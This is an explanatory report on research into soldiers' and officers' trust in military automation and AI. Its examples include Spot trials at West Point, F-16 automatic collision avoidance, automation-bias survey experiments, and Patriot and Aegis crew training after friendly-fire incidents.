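Gunners rated the automatic driving poorly although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced their ratings. If so, one operator's bad experience could make a whole crew reluctant to use a system. That caution is useful if the system has a real fault, but a one-off accident could also keep the crew from using a system that works.

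The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs to look for signs of good teamwork in the crews' speech. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6–8% of what the crews said, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. The researchers suggest that counting such words might eventually improve on existing measures of trust. Four runs are too few to establish this, and a crew that finds more targets will naturally talk more about seeing them.

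Some Army publicity has been more optimistic. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a simulated gunnery exercise with crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The researchers ran the exercise to find out which measures of trust might be useful in later studies, so it could not justify such a strong headline.

### Explanations do not make up for mistakes

If soldiers distrust a machine because they can't tell what it is doing, an obvious remedy is for it to display its reasoning. U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a simulation in which Julia Wright and other researchers tested this for the Army. Participants watched soldiers and a small ground robot move through a training course. The simulated soldiers always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted them and responded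 wrongly.

The robot always displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. In some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decisions. With or without this extra information, participants who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less than those who saw no mistakes. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes, but they stayed less confident in their own judgement of it. The extra information raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

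A well-calibrated person should lose some trust in a robot after it makes a mistake, so the finding is mostly reassuring. It would be a problem if participants lost more trust than one error justified. The participants only watched the robot and had nothing to lose if it failed.

Explaining the cause of a fault is different from explaining the logic behind a decision, and Wright's experiment did not test it. The Fort Carson soldiers may have needed explanations of faults. For example, a crew that learned its cameras cut out only when the vehicle was turning could distrust them during turns and use them the rest of the time.

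### A robot dog that cadets could ignore

Researchers at the US Military Academy at West Point gave cadets Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and let them decide whether to use it. Spot can climb stairs and has cameras that cover every direction. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira, writing for Modern War Institute, report that 357 cadets took part during their summer field training. About three in four had never used a robot in military training. The researchers spent only a couple of minutes explaining what Spot could do, because they did not want to influence the cadets' plans.

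Cadets gave Spot orders in ordinary speech, such as telling it to crouch behind a tree. A researcher then steered it by remote control so that it appeared to respond by itself. This made Spot's behaviour more consistent, but the exercise therefore measured reactions to a robot with a person's understanding of language and tactics. Autonomous software might have misunderstood the same orders.

It is also unclear how autonomous the cadets thought Spot was. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), another analysis of the exercise, found that the more cadets trusted the person operating Spot, the more they trusted and relied on the robot. They evidently knew enough about the operator to have an opinion, so some of their trust in Spot may have been trust in a person, as it was for ground troops who worked with Reaper crews.

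The cadets' choices depended heavily on the mission. Of the platoons that had to raid a group of buildings, a few left Spot behind and others kept it in reserve, but many sent it ahead to scout or clear rooms. Most cadets on the raid did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end. One cadet said Spot had walked through an area with a trip mine, which would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty.

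Other cadets had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long march through dense woods. Some were keen on Spot at first, and one compared it to the Terminator. But on the march they found it noisy, hesitant on rough ground and "slower than our pace", and they abandoned it.

Segars and Rovira fairly describe this as a loss of trust, but the cadets' judgement also seems sound, because a loud robot that can't keep up is a burden on a march that is supposed to be a surprise. The platoons that never gave Spot an order during the raid are a clearer case of possible undertrust, since other platoons found it useful for the same job. Those cadets may still have had good reason to ignore it, as learning to use an unfamiliar robot would have distracted them from a difficult exercise.

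The researchers also analysed questionnaires from 55 cadets whose squads had Spot with them. Cadets tended to trust Spot more if they found it likeable (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match), intelligent (0.36) or safe (0.32). Trust had no significant link with finding it humanlike or lifelike. This fits the interviews with bomb disposal technicians, who gave robots human names but did not trust them more as a result.

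A correlation can't show that making a robot likeable would make soldiers trust it, because cadets may have come to like Spot after it did something useful. The questionnaires also went only to squads that had the robot, so they leave out the platoons that didn't want to use it.

### How sure an AI must be before a soldier acts

Spot was unarmed because its manufacturer forbids arming it. The Army's armament researchers have asked soldiers how much certainty they would want with armed machines. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires given at field exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024.

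In the largest trial, 140 soldiers rated statements about battlefield robots. Another 88 questionnaires contained written answers about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Opinions ranged from never using such a weapon to letting AI identify and attack targets unaided. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and finding targets. They expected AI to make them more lethal and reduce their workload, but did not regard it as a teammate.

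The third questionnaire, with 22 responses, asked soldiers what level of confidence an AI would have to report before they would act on its output. It asked this about a human target, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at several stages from finding the target to attacking it. Soldiers wanted at least 60%, and the average was between 70% and 80%. Mezzacappa and colleagues give one range for all three targets, so their summary doesn't show whether soldiers demanded more certainty before acting against a person. They advise caution because so few people responded. A pilot questionnaire on how rules of engagement affect the threshold had only ten responses.

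These thresholds look surprisingly low compared with the written answers, in which some soldiers demanded 100% accuracy in recognising civilians and friendly forces. If an AI's confidence scores were accurate, 25 of every 100 targets it labelled hostile with 75% confidence would not be hostile, which no one who insisted on perfect accuracy could accept. Some soldiers may have been thinking of a mild action, such as pointing a camera at the target, or expected to check the target themselves before firing. Others may have read "75% confident" as a general sign of quality without working out how many errors it implied. Researchers could follow up by asking soldiers how many wrong targets in 100 they would accept for each action, which would be harder to misread.

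Commanders wanted to try a system themselves in many difficult conditions before relying on it. After that, they most valued the word of soldiers who had used it. Respondents also asked for the system's record of success and failure on similar missions.

Giving soldiers direct experience of new weapons can be difficult. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing. In the live-fire trial, 18 soldiers used drones to drop training rounds until all three drones had broken. Six others trained with an armed four-legged robot, but it malfunctioned, and only four adjusted its sights and completed a practice round. After these failures, soldiers would have had good reason to place little trust in either weapon.

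The same researchers were trying to build a better questionnaire, because earlier ones had mostly relied on civilians or young service members with little field experience. When they checked which answers went together, the answers to one group of questions expressing trust did not follow the expected pattern. They concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, and that some of its questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

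### How an F-16 pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or passed out in a hard turn. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The software of that name (Auto GCAS) takes control when a crash is imminent. The Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014.

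According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to work out where the jet is heading. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the software waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. Once the danger has passed, it returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have to do anything, but there is an override, according to Defence Blog. Pilots can also switch the system off.

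On 5 May 2016, a foreign pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16, and the jet's automatic collision avoidance system rolled it upright and saved him. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. According to Air Force Reserve Command, they met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died in 2001 when his jet, which lacked the system, flew into the ground.

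Auto GCAS "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to Air Force slides cleared for release in 2017 and published in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Engineers had been developing it since at least 1983. Pilots mainly worried that it would take over when they didn't need help. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack.

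The designers therefore decided that the system must first do no harm, then not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent a crash. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how flight tests quantified the second aim. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

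From these flights, engineers worked out how late a recovery had to begin to avoid annoying pilots. The time between that point and the last moment the jet could still clear the ground is called the nuisance budget. If the budget were 1.5 seconds, the software would have to start the pull-up within the 1.5 seconds before that last moment. Starting earlier would annoy an alert pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Earlier designers had measured the threshold in height, which works badly because a jet in level flight at 500 feet may be safe while one diving through 500 feet may have no time left.

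### What won pilots over

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the automatic collision avoidance system. The pilots became much more accepting once they no longer feared that it would interfere with their flying. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its 5 G pull-up was the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the jet nears the point where the software will act, so pilots are not surprised when it does.

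Test pilots had helped to develop the system and had watched it work many times, which makes them an unusual group. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, attribute its success partly to how well the engineers' and test pilots' cultures matched. Pilots in ordinary squadrons were not involved in this way. In a survey of 142 of them, only about 12% said they had experienced an activation. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), also based on answers from 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong link between thinking the system useful and using it.

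Most of these pilots must have formed their opinion of Auto-GCAS's usefulness from training and from what others told them, so known saves could matter a great deal. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about topics that included stories and reputation. According to the Air Force slides, which list four confirmed saves, "visibility" helped to build trust, as did consulting pilots, making the system's behaviour clear and improving the design in stages. The slides don't show how much the saves contributed compared with the other factors.

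The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest published total, which is undated, shows that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is strong evidence that the system is worth having, but to judge how far to trust it, pilots would also need to know how many jets hit the ground with it switched on and how often it took over unnecessarily. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes into the ground. According to Lyons and colleagues, that figure was a design goal based on past accidents, so it may not hold for new kinds of accident.

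### Why pilots accepted automation that vehicle crews avoided

The maturity of the technology explains much of the difference in trust. By 2014, engineers had worked on Auto GCAS for about three decades, while the Fort Carson soldiers received vehicles whose features were still under development. It is fairer to compare the vehicle crews' distrust with the pilots' early resistance, which suggests that crews might accept a later model. Winning the pilots over took time, but it also required the designers to address their specific objection to unwanted interventions.

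The benefits of automation were also easier for pilots to see than for the Fort Carson crews. A pilot who has passed out will die unless something else flies the jet. The main benefit of a robotic vehicle is that nobody has to sit in it, and the crews already had that when they drove it remotely by hand. Automatic driving added little and was subject to a speed limit.

Auto GCAS also requires much less trust from its users. It acts for a few seconds on very rare occasions, and most pilots never see it act. The operator of a self-driving vehicle has to trust it for the whole journey and notices every wrong turn. Because Auto GCAS rarely intervenes, it seldom annoys pilots, but they also have few chances to discover a fault.

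Vehicle crews and pilots could both override the machine, so that ability can't explain the difference between them. The crews overrode it constantly. Pilots may have needed the override before they would accept the system, though an unconscious pilot can't use it.

What happens when the user does nothing may matter more. Auto GCAS protects a pilot who leaves it on, whereas the vehicle crews and West Point cadets had to decide to use their machines and work out how. The Air Force slides also discuss a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard, including the question of why there was such reluctance to use automation. A system that starts by itself avoids that problem, so leaving it on is weaker evidence of trust than choosing to use a system that the user must start.

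Pilots could come to trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always save the jet might fly more aggressively, and could use the arrows on the display to judge how close to the ground he can go. They don't report that any pilot had done so. If pilots did, the number of saves could rise, because the system would be rescuing them from dangers they would otherwise have avoided. Comparing how low pilots fly with the system on and off would detect this better than counting saves.

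The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and their electronic-warfare version, the Growler, according to Aviation Week (2026). It could then compare flight data from before and after the installation to see whether its pilots begin to fly closer to the ground.

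## Survey experiments with cadets and officers

If pilots fly lower after the Navy installs a new system, the cause may be the system, a new commander or a new mission. Researchers can rule out such rival causes with a survey experiment. They write versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as whether advice comes from software or a person, and give each respondent a version at random. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in every other way, so a large difference in their answers must come from the difference between the versions. Researchers can seldom isolate one difference in field accounts. The controllers who preferred jets to drones, for example, were comparing aircraft that differed in their crews, weapons and view of the ground.

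Surveys also leave out most of what makes these decisions hard in war, including the risk that a wrong one will kill someone. Paul Lushenko, who surveyed senior American officers, acknowledges that his questions could not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. West Point cadets typically finished another survey in 12 minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may watch its screens for hours before anything happens.

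### Changing an answer because a robot disagreed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far members of the public would follow an unreliable robot's advice. The researchers told participants that a drone was visiting places that held either violent enemies or civilians, and showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which one it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

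The robot said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, which was online, 423 American adults did so in 67.3% of such cases. When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants still changed their answer 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

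This was overtrust, because random advice deserves no trust, but it was not necessarily careless. Participants never found out whether they had been right, and those who changed their minds had been only about 50% confident in their first answer. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the students about four times in twelve, so six disagreements were only weak evidence that the advice was random. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good at the task. Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which suggests that they resisted advice to kill somewhat more than advice to hold fire.

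### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to air defence. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback on their answers, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

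After most answers, respondents received advice and could change their minds. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and a better balance among the best informed. But the best informed changed their answers even less often than the novices, so it isn't possible to tell from these rates alone who was well calibrated.

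Whether people's changes improved their answers is better evidence. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn had assumed that military personnel would do this task much as the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in May 2025 for *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). They invited cadets from a course that all West Point cadets take, and 236 (45%) took part. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

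They recorded automation bias when a respondent changed an answer to follow wrong advice from the AI, and algorithm aversion when a respondent did not follow correct advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed roughly 8% of the wrong advice and the public 18%. Algorithm aversion was almost identical in the two groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

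The figures for aversion are much less reliable than those for automation bias. With 236 cadets each playing five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, about 524 rounds should have included advice, which is close to the study's count of 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. This would explain why cadets appear to have rejected nearly 90% of the AI's correct advice. The advice was also no better than a coin toss overall, so a cadet who ignored all of it would have done no worse on average.

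Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, partly because of how they responded to the descriptions of the advisers. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, but the well-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment, so they were responding to a claim about reliability and not to performance. An officer who responds the same way to a manufacturer's claims could be badly misled, as the inflated record of Patriot's success in 1991 showed.

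Both groups followed wrong advice far less often than Holbrook's participants did. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the West Point analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI and the respondent agreed. Still, being able to check the advice probably made a large difference, since the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. Many military operators are in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants. The crew of *Gettysburg*, for example, had no guide that would have told them whose aircraft they were looking at. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

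### Whether West Point trains better judgement or selects for it

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. The experiment's random assignment can't confirm this explanation, because people were not assigned to West Point at random.

Their explanation has some merit. West Point teaches all cadets about AI and made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on questions about AI. Defense One (2026) reported that West Point's efforts "seemed to work".

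But the gap barely changed when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for background in AI, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, which suggests that knowledge of AI doesn't explain it. The adjusted rates of following wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. People with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice either. These results don't rule out an effect of AI education, because Kahn and colleagues tested for a straight-line relationship, whereas Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve, and the knowledge test had only two questions.

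Selection could explain the gap equally well. West Point chooses its cadets from many applicants, all of whom want a career in which they may have to identify targets. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should allow for this, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill, because a person who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

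Cadets may also have tried harder than the public respondents. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias had used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. If some public respondents hurried through the aircraft survey, the cadets would look better calibrated even if West Point had taught them nothing about AI.

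The two groups also took the survey three years apart. The public answered in 2022, in nine countries, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge has changed little since 2022, but they accept that newer tools account for some of the cadets' familiarity with AI. American students outside the military might also have done better in 2025 than the public did in 2022.

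The study therefore shows that the two groups differ, but not why, and it gives little reason to favor training over selection as the explanation. A fairer test would give the task to cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, and to students at a selective civilian university at the same times. If West Point's teaching works, the cadets should improve more than the civilians.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

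*Black Box Warfare* (2026) also found little sign of automation bias when it tested a realistic copy of a military targeting aid on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), apparently about the same research, says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

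These results seem to contradict the officers who described approving Lavender's targets in seconds, but survey participants have no superior demanding more targets and no permission to skip checks. If people are wary of targeting software when left to themselves, that strengthens the case that the short reviews came more from policy and pressure than from a natural tendency to trust machines.

Preferring a human source can be reasonable, because the software may be the less reliable of the two. If more detail makes people readier to approve a strike, it may also make them readier to approve strikes on the wrong targets. To find out, researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how often participants reject them.

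### What senior officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. He asked how far they would trust AI that had various features, but did not test how they would use it. According to the Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. They were not a representative sample of the US military.

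He used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent rates several imaginary products whose features vary at random. The officers read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Each description combined nine features:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence
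- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it.

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed trust on average.

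| Change in the description | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

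Civilian deaths changed trust by about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. Officers also trusted AI more when it saved many soldiers. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space, or on whether an ally or an adversary also used it. Officers trusted AI almost exactly as much under American regulation as under the international regulation that Lushenko stresses, so trust probably depended on whether anyone regulated it.

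The officers trusted AI that a person operated manually less than AI that shared control with a person. When the purpose was a strike, they trusted fully autonomous AI even less. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", a stricter standard than the average in the Army's field questionnaires.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it will probably perform as expected. But an officer could be certain that a weapon would work as designed and still reject it because it would kill a thousand civilians. The largest effect in the survey may therefore reflect what officers find acceptable more than what they expect the machine to do. The descriptions also gave the number of deaths in advance, which a commander deciding whether to use a new system would not know.

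In November 2023, Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution West Point cadets showed. The two groups may differ, or young officers may say they would accept an inaccurate system in general but reject specific advice that looks wrong.

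### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour under fire

Experiments that measured both attitudes and behaviour show mixed results on whether attitudes predict behaviour. On a general scale of trust in AI from 0 to 1, West Point cadets scored 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Individual scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice either. The groups differed more clearly on whether AI is more accurate than people. On balance, cadets disagreed that it is, while the public agreed.

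Holbrook's participants changed their answers more often if they considered the robot intelligent. However, they rated its intelligence after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had followed its advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing an AI as well tested made more difference to people whose trust in AI was above average. General trust may affect whether people take evidence about a system into account, as well as how often they rely on it.

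People can also follow advice from a source they distrust. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, some participants doubted that a computer could understand morality but still agreed with its recommendation because fewer people would die.

No published study appears to have measured soldiers' trust in a machine and then recorded how the same soldiers used it in combat. The simulator study of military aviators comes closer than the surveys, but the aviators were in no danger. Their trust ratings did not predict use.

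It is hard to predict whether officers under fire would trust a machine's recommendations too much or too little. An exhausted officer might accept one just to save effort, while an officer who fears killing civilians might reject a correct recommendation.

An army could begin to test whether soldiers' stated trust in a system matches how they use it, without putting anyone in extra danger. Before a unit deploys, researchers could ask its soldiers how often they expect the system to be right in several situations, then compare the answers with logs of when the soldiers accept or override it. The researchers would have to keep individual answers from commanders, because soldiers who know their commander favours a system may report more trust in it than they have.

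## What training and doctrine have changed

The Army board that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard", as Hawley and Mares recount in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007). The US Army and Navy have since changed how they train air-defence crews, and several governments have issued guidance on military AI. It is much easier to find out what these measures require than whether they have reduced mistakes.

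### What investigators wanted Patriot crews to practise

The Army Research Laboratory recommended giving soldiers, not the computer, the final say over firing, and raising crews' expertise. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", events that nobody had told them to expect. Hawley and Mares warned that adding false missiles like those of 2003 to the training would not be enough, because the next war would produce different anomalies. They wanted crews to avoid both "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

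The Navy had done something similar after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. After more than ten years of research, it concluded that marginally skilled operators can't build a good picture of a battle, however sophisticated their displays. It also found that crews need practice in adapting to the unexpected, and that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals. These lessons were decades old when *Gettysburg*'s team failed to help its captain regain his grasp of the situation.

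Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguish routine expertise, which crews use when equipment works as it should, from adaptive expertise, which they use when it doesn't. Crews need routine expertise before they can develop adaptive expertise. They argue that trainers should not rely too much on free play, because crews also need deliberate practice, or repeated work on a particular difficulty with feedback each time.

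### How practice with failures calibrates trust

Crews rarely learn about failures from ordinary use. If a system misclassifies one track in 500, a crew that handles 100 tracks in its time together has an 82% chance of never seeing an error, and may well conclude that the system is always right. Trainers can correct this by planting errors in a simulation and telling the crew afterwards which tracks the system had misclassified.

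Exercises that include system failures should teach a crew what a failure looks like, how to check for one and what to do next. Hawley argues that crews have to build trust gradually, by learning from experience when they can rely on the system and when they need to check it more closely. But an exercise with too many failures can also teach a crew to expect them more often than they occur in real use.

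In an invented example, an odd speed reading appears on 80% of false missile tracks and 5% of real ones. In an exercise with 50 of each, a crew that holds fire whenever it sees the odd reading will be right in 94% of those cases. In a war with 50 real missiles for every false track, the crew would be wrong in 76% of those cases and would let through about three real missiles for each false track it correctly ignored.

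Trainers have to teach crews how to recognize a failure and, separately, how often to expect failures in the coming operation. Exercises can include many errors to teach the signs, but crews also need some long runs in which nearly everything works.

Soldiers who have learned a system's quirks take that knowledge with them when they rotate to another job. A software update may remove a fault that a crew has learned to watch for and introduce another, so the crew doubts the system in the wrong places. Simulators only partly help because, Hawley warns, the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are also the hardest to train for.

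### The 2006 upgrade test

The Army soon had a chance to try better training. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a Patriot unit prepared for the software upgrade test in which crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Its soldiers completed the training events but did not meet their performance objectives, individually or as crews. Hawley, whose team observed the training, reports that trainers concentrated on getting through the events, gave too little attention to fighting an air battle, set inadequate standards and provided poor feedback.

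The test also included a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. By adding it, the Army implicitly accepted that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement alone. More people with more information should catch more errors, though the *Gettysburg* shootdown later showed that a full team in such a center can still fire on its own side.

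The crews were so poorly prepared that it was hard to judge what the new center had contributed. Army evaluators concluded that the current training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the upgrade. Yet according to Hawley, those who requested the software's release to units mostly ignored these problems.

Hawley attributes such omissions partly to the Army's testing, in which the Army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of how well the system worked. Officials could then dismiss a crew's mistakes as a training problem for someone to fix later. His review of 20 years of Patriot assessments found that most of these problems were never fixed.

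### What had changed by 2017

In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight of decisions to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors encouraged trainees to question the computer's classifications and showed them how. A crew with this training in 2003 might have checked the speed of the supposed missile before firing the shot that killed Lieutenant White.

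But training had not become much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Operators still moved on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced something they had not trained for. This suggests that crews had learned to recognise the incidents of 2003 better than a failing system in general, a problem Hawley and Mares had warned of ten years earlier.

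Hawley gives no error rates, so the errors may have become rarer without stopping. He had also spent years recommending changes that the Army was slow to make, but researchers at another Army institute reached a similar view of the training. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) write that courses for most air defenders still emphasised technical knowledge of the system over decision-making.

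They built a desktop program to fill the gap. It puts the user in charge of an imaginary air-defence mission in the southeastern United States and presents events that experienced Patriot soldiers say force a decision. It then scores and reviews the user's choices. The program uses only unclassified information and does not simulate Patriot's sensitive capabilities, so the Army could distribute it widely.

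Soldiers from an air-defence brigade at Fort Bragg tried the program and rated their own skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six, far more areas than chance would be likely to produce. But people who have just taken a course they found useful may overrate what they learned. To show that the program calibrates trust, researchers would have to give trained and untrained crews a mix of correct and incorrect classifications and count how many of each kind each group accepts. The institute sent copies to the Army's air-defence school and several units, but this does not mean the program became part of the curriculum.

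### Patriot crews today

Some of the added oversight depends on Army officers who work with the Air Force to control engagements. *Eyes on the skies* (Aronson) describes a virtual exercise in Europe that certifies these officers through a simulated attack, with participants from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps. Such exercises let the services practise sharing information, which they did badly in 2003. They would also test whether participants' trust in the computer matches its reliability if the organisers included friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

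The Army has also made the equipment easier to learn. A sergeant at a 2022 test said in the U.S. Army's *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades* that soldiers no longer had to memorise a full database and "just need to know key words now". This could free time for practising judgement, which soldiers still need to recognise when an easy-to-use display is wrong. It could also tempt the Army to shorten training, although Hawley calls it a common myth that people need less expertise as automation increases.

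Crews have little time to spare. In *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, Trevithick (2025) reports that the Army described its Patriot units as its "most stressed force element" and planned four more battalions. The new battalions should eventually ease the strain, but the Army will have to find crews for them, and many of those soldiers will probably be inexperienced.

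The US Army plans to introduce a new Patriot job for about 300 soldiers on 1 October 2026, but reports disagree about what it involves. Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) reports that it merges two existing jobs, one in fire control and one on the launchers. If so, each soldier would have to stay proficient in two complex systems, and crews deployed in the Middle East may have no time to learn the second, according to Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026). Task & Purpose, however, describes a specialist repairer who will work alongside the existing operators and replace them only in some cases. Under that arrangement, operators might spend less time on maintenance and more on practising engagements.

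No public test results since Hawley's 2017 account seem to show whether Patriot crews have become better at catching the computer's mistakes. The Army may well have such results, because it tests each major upgrade with soldiers.

### The Navy after *Gettysburg*

By the time the Navy published its investigation of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, it had begun 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, officials told TWZ. They said repairs to the IFF software across the fleet were still under way.

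Repairing IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment should prevent some mistakes even if crews learn nothing, because fewer friendly aircraft will appear without a label. But it won't teach crews to notice the next breakdown. A missing reply is also much stronger evidence of a missile when IFF works well, so sailors who learned to dismiss missing replies on a ship with faulty IFF might hesitate too long once it is repaired.

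During the repairs, this could easily happen to sailors who move between ships. They need to know the state of the equipment on their current ship, and the watch handover is the obvious time to tell them.

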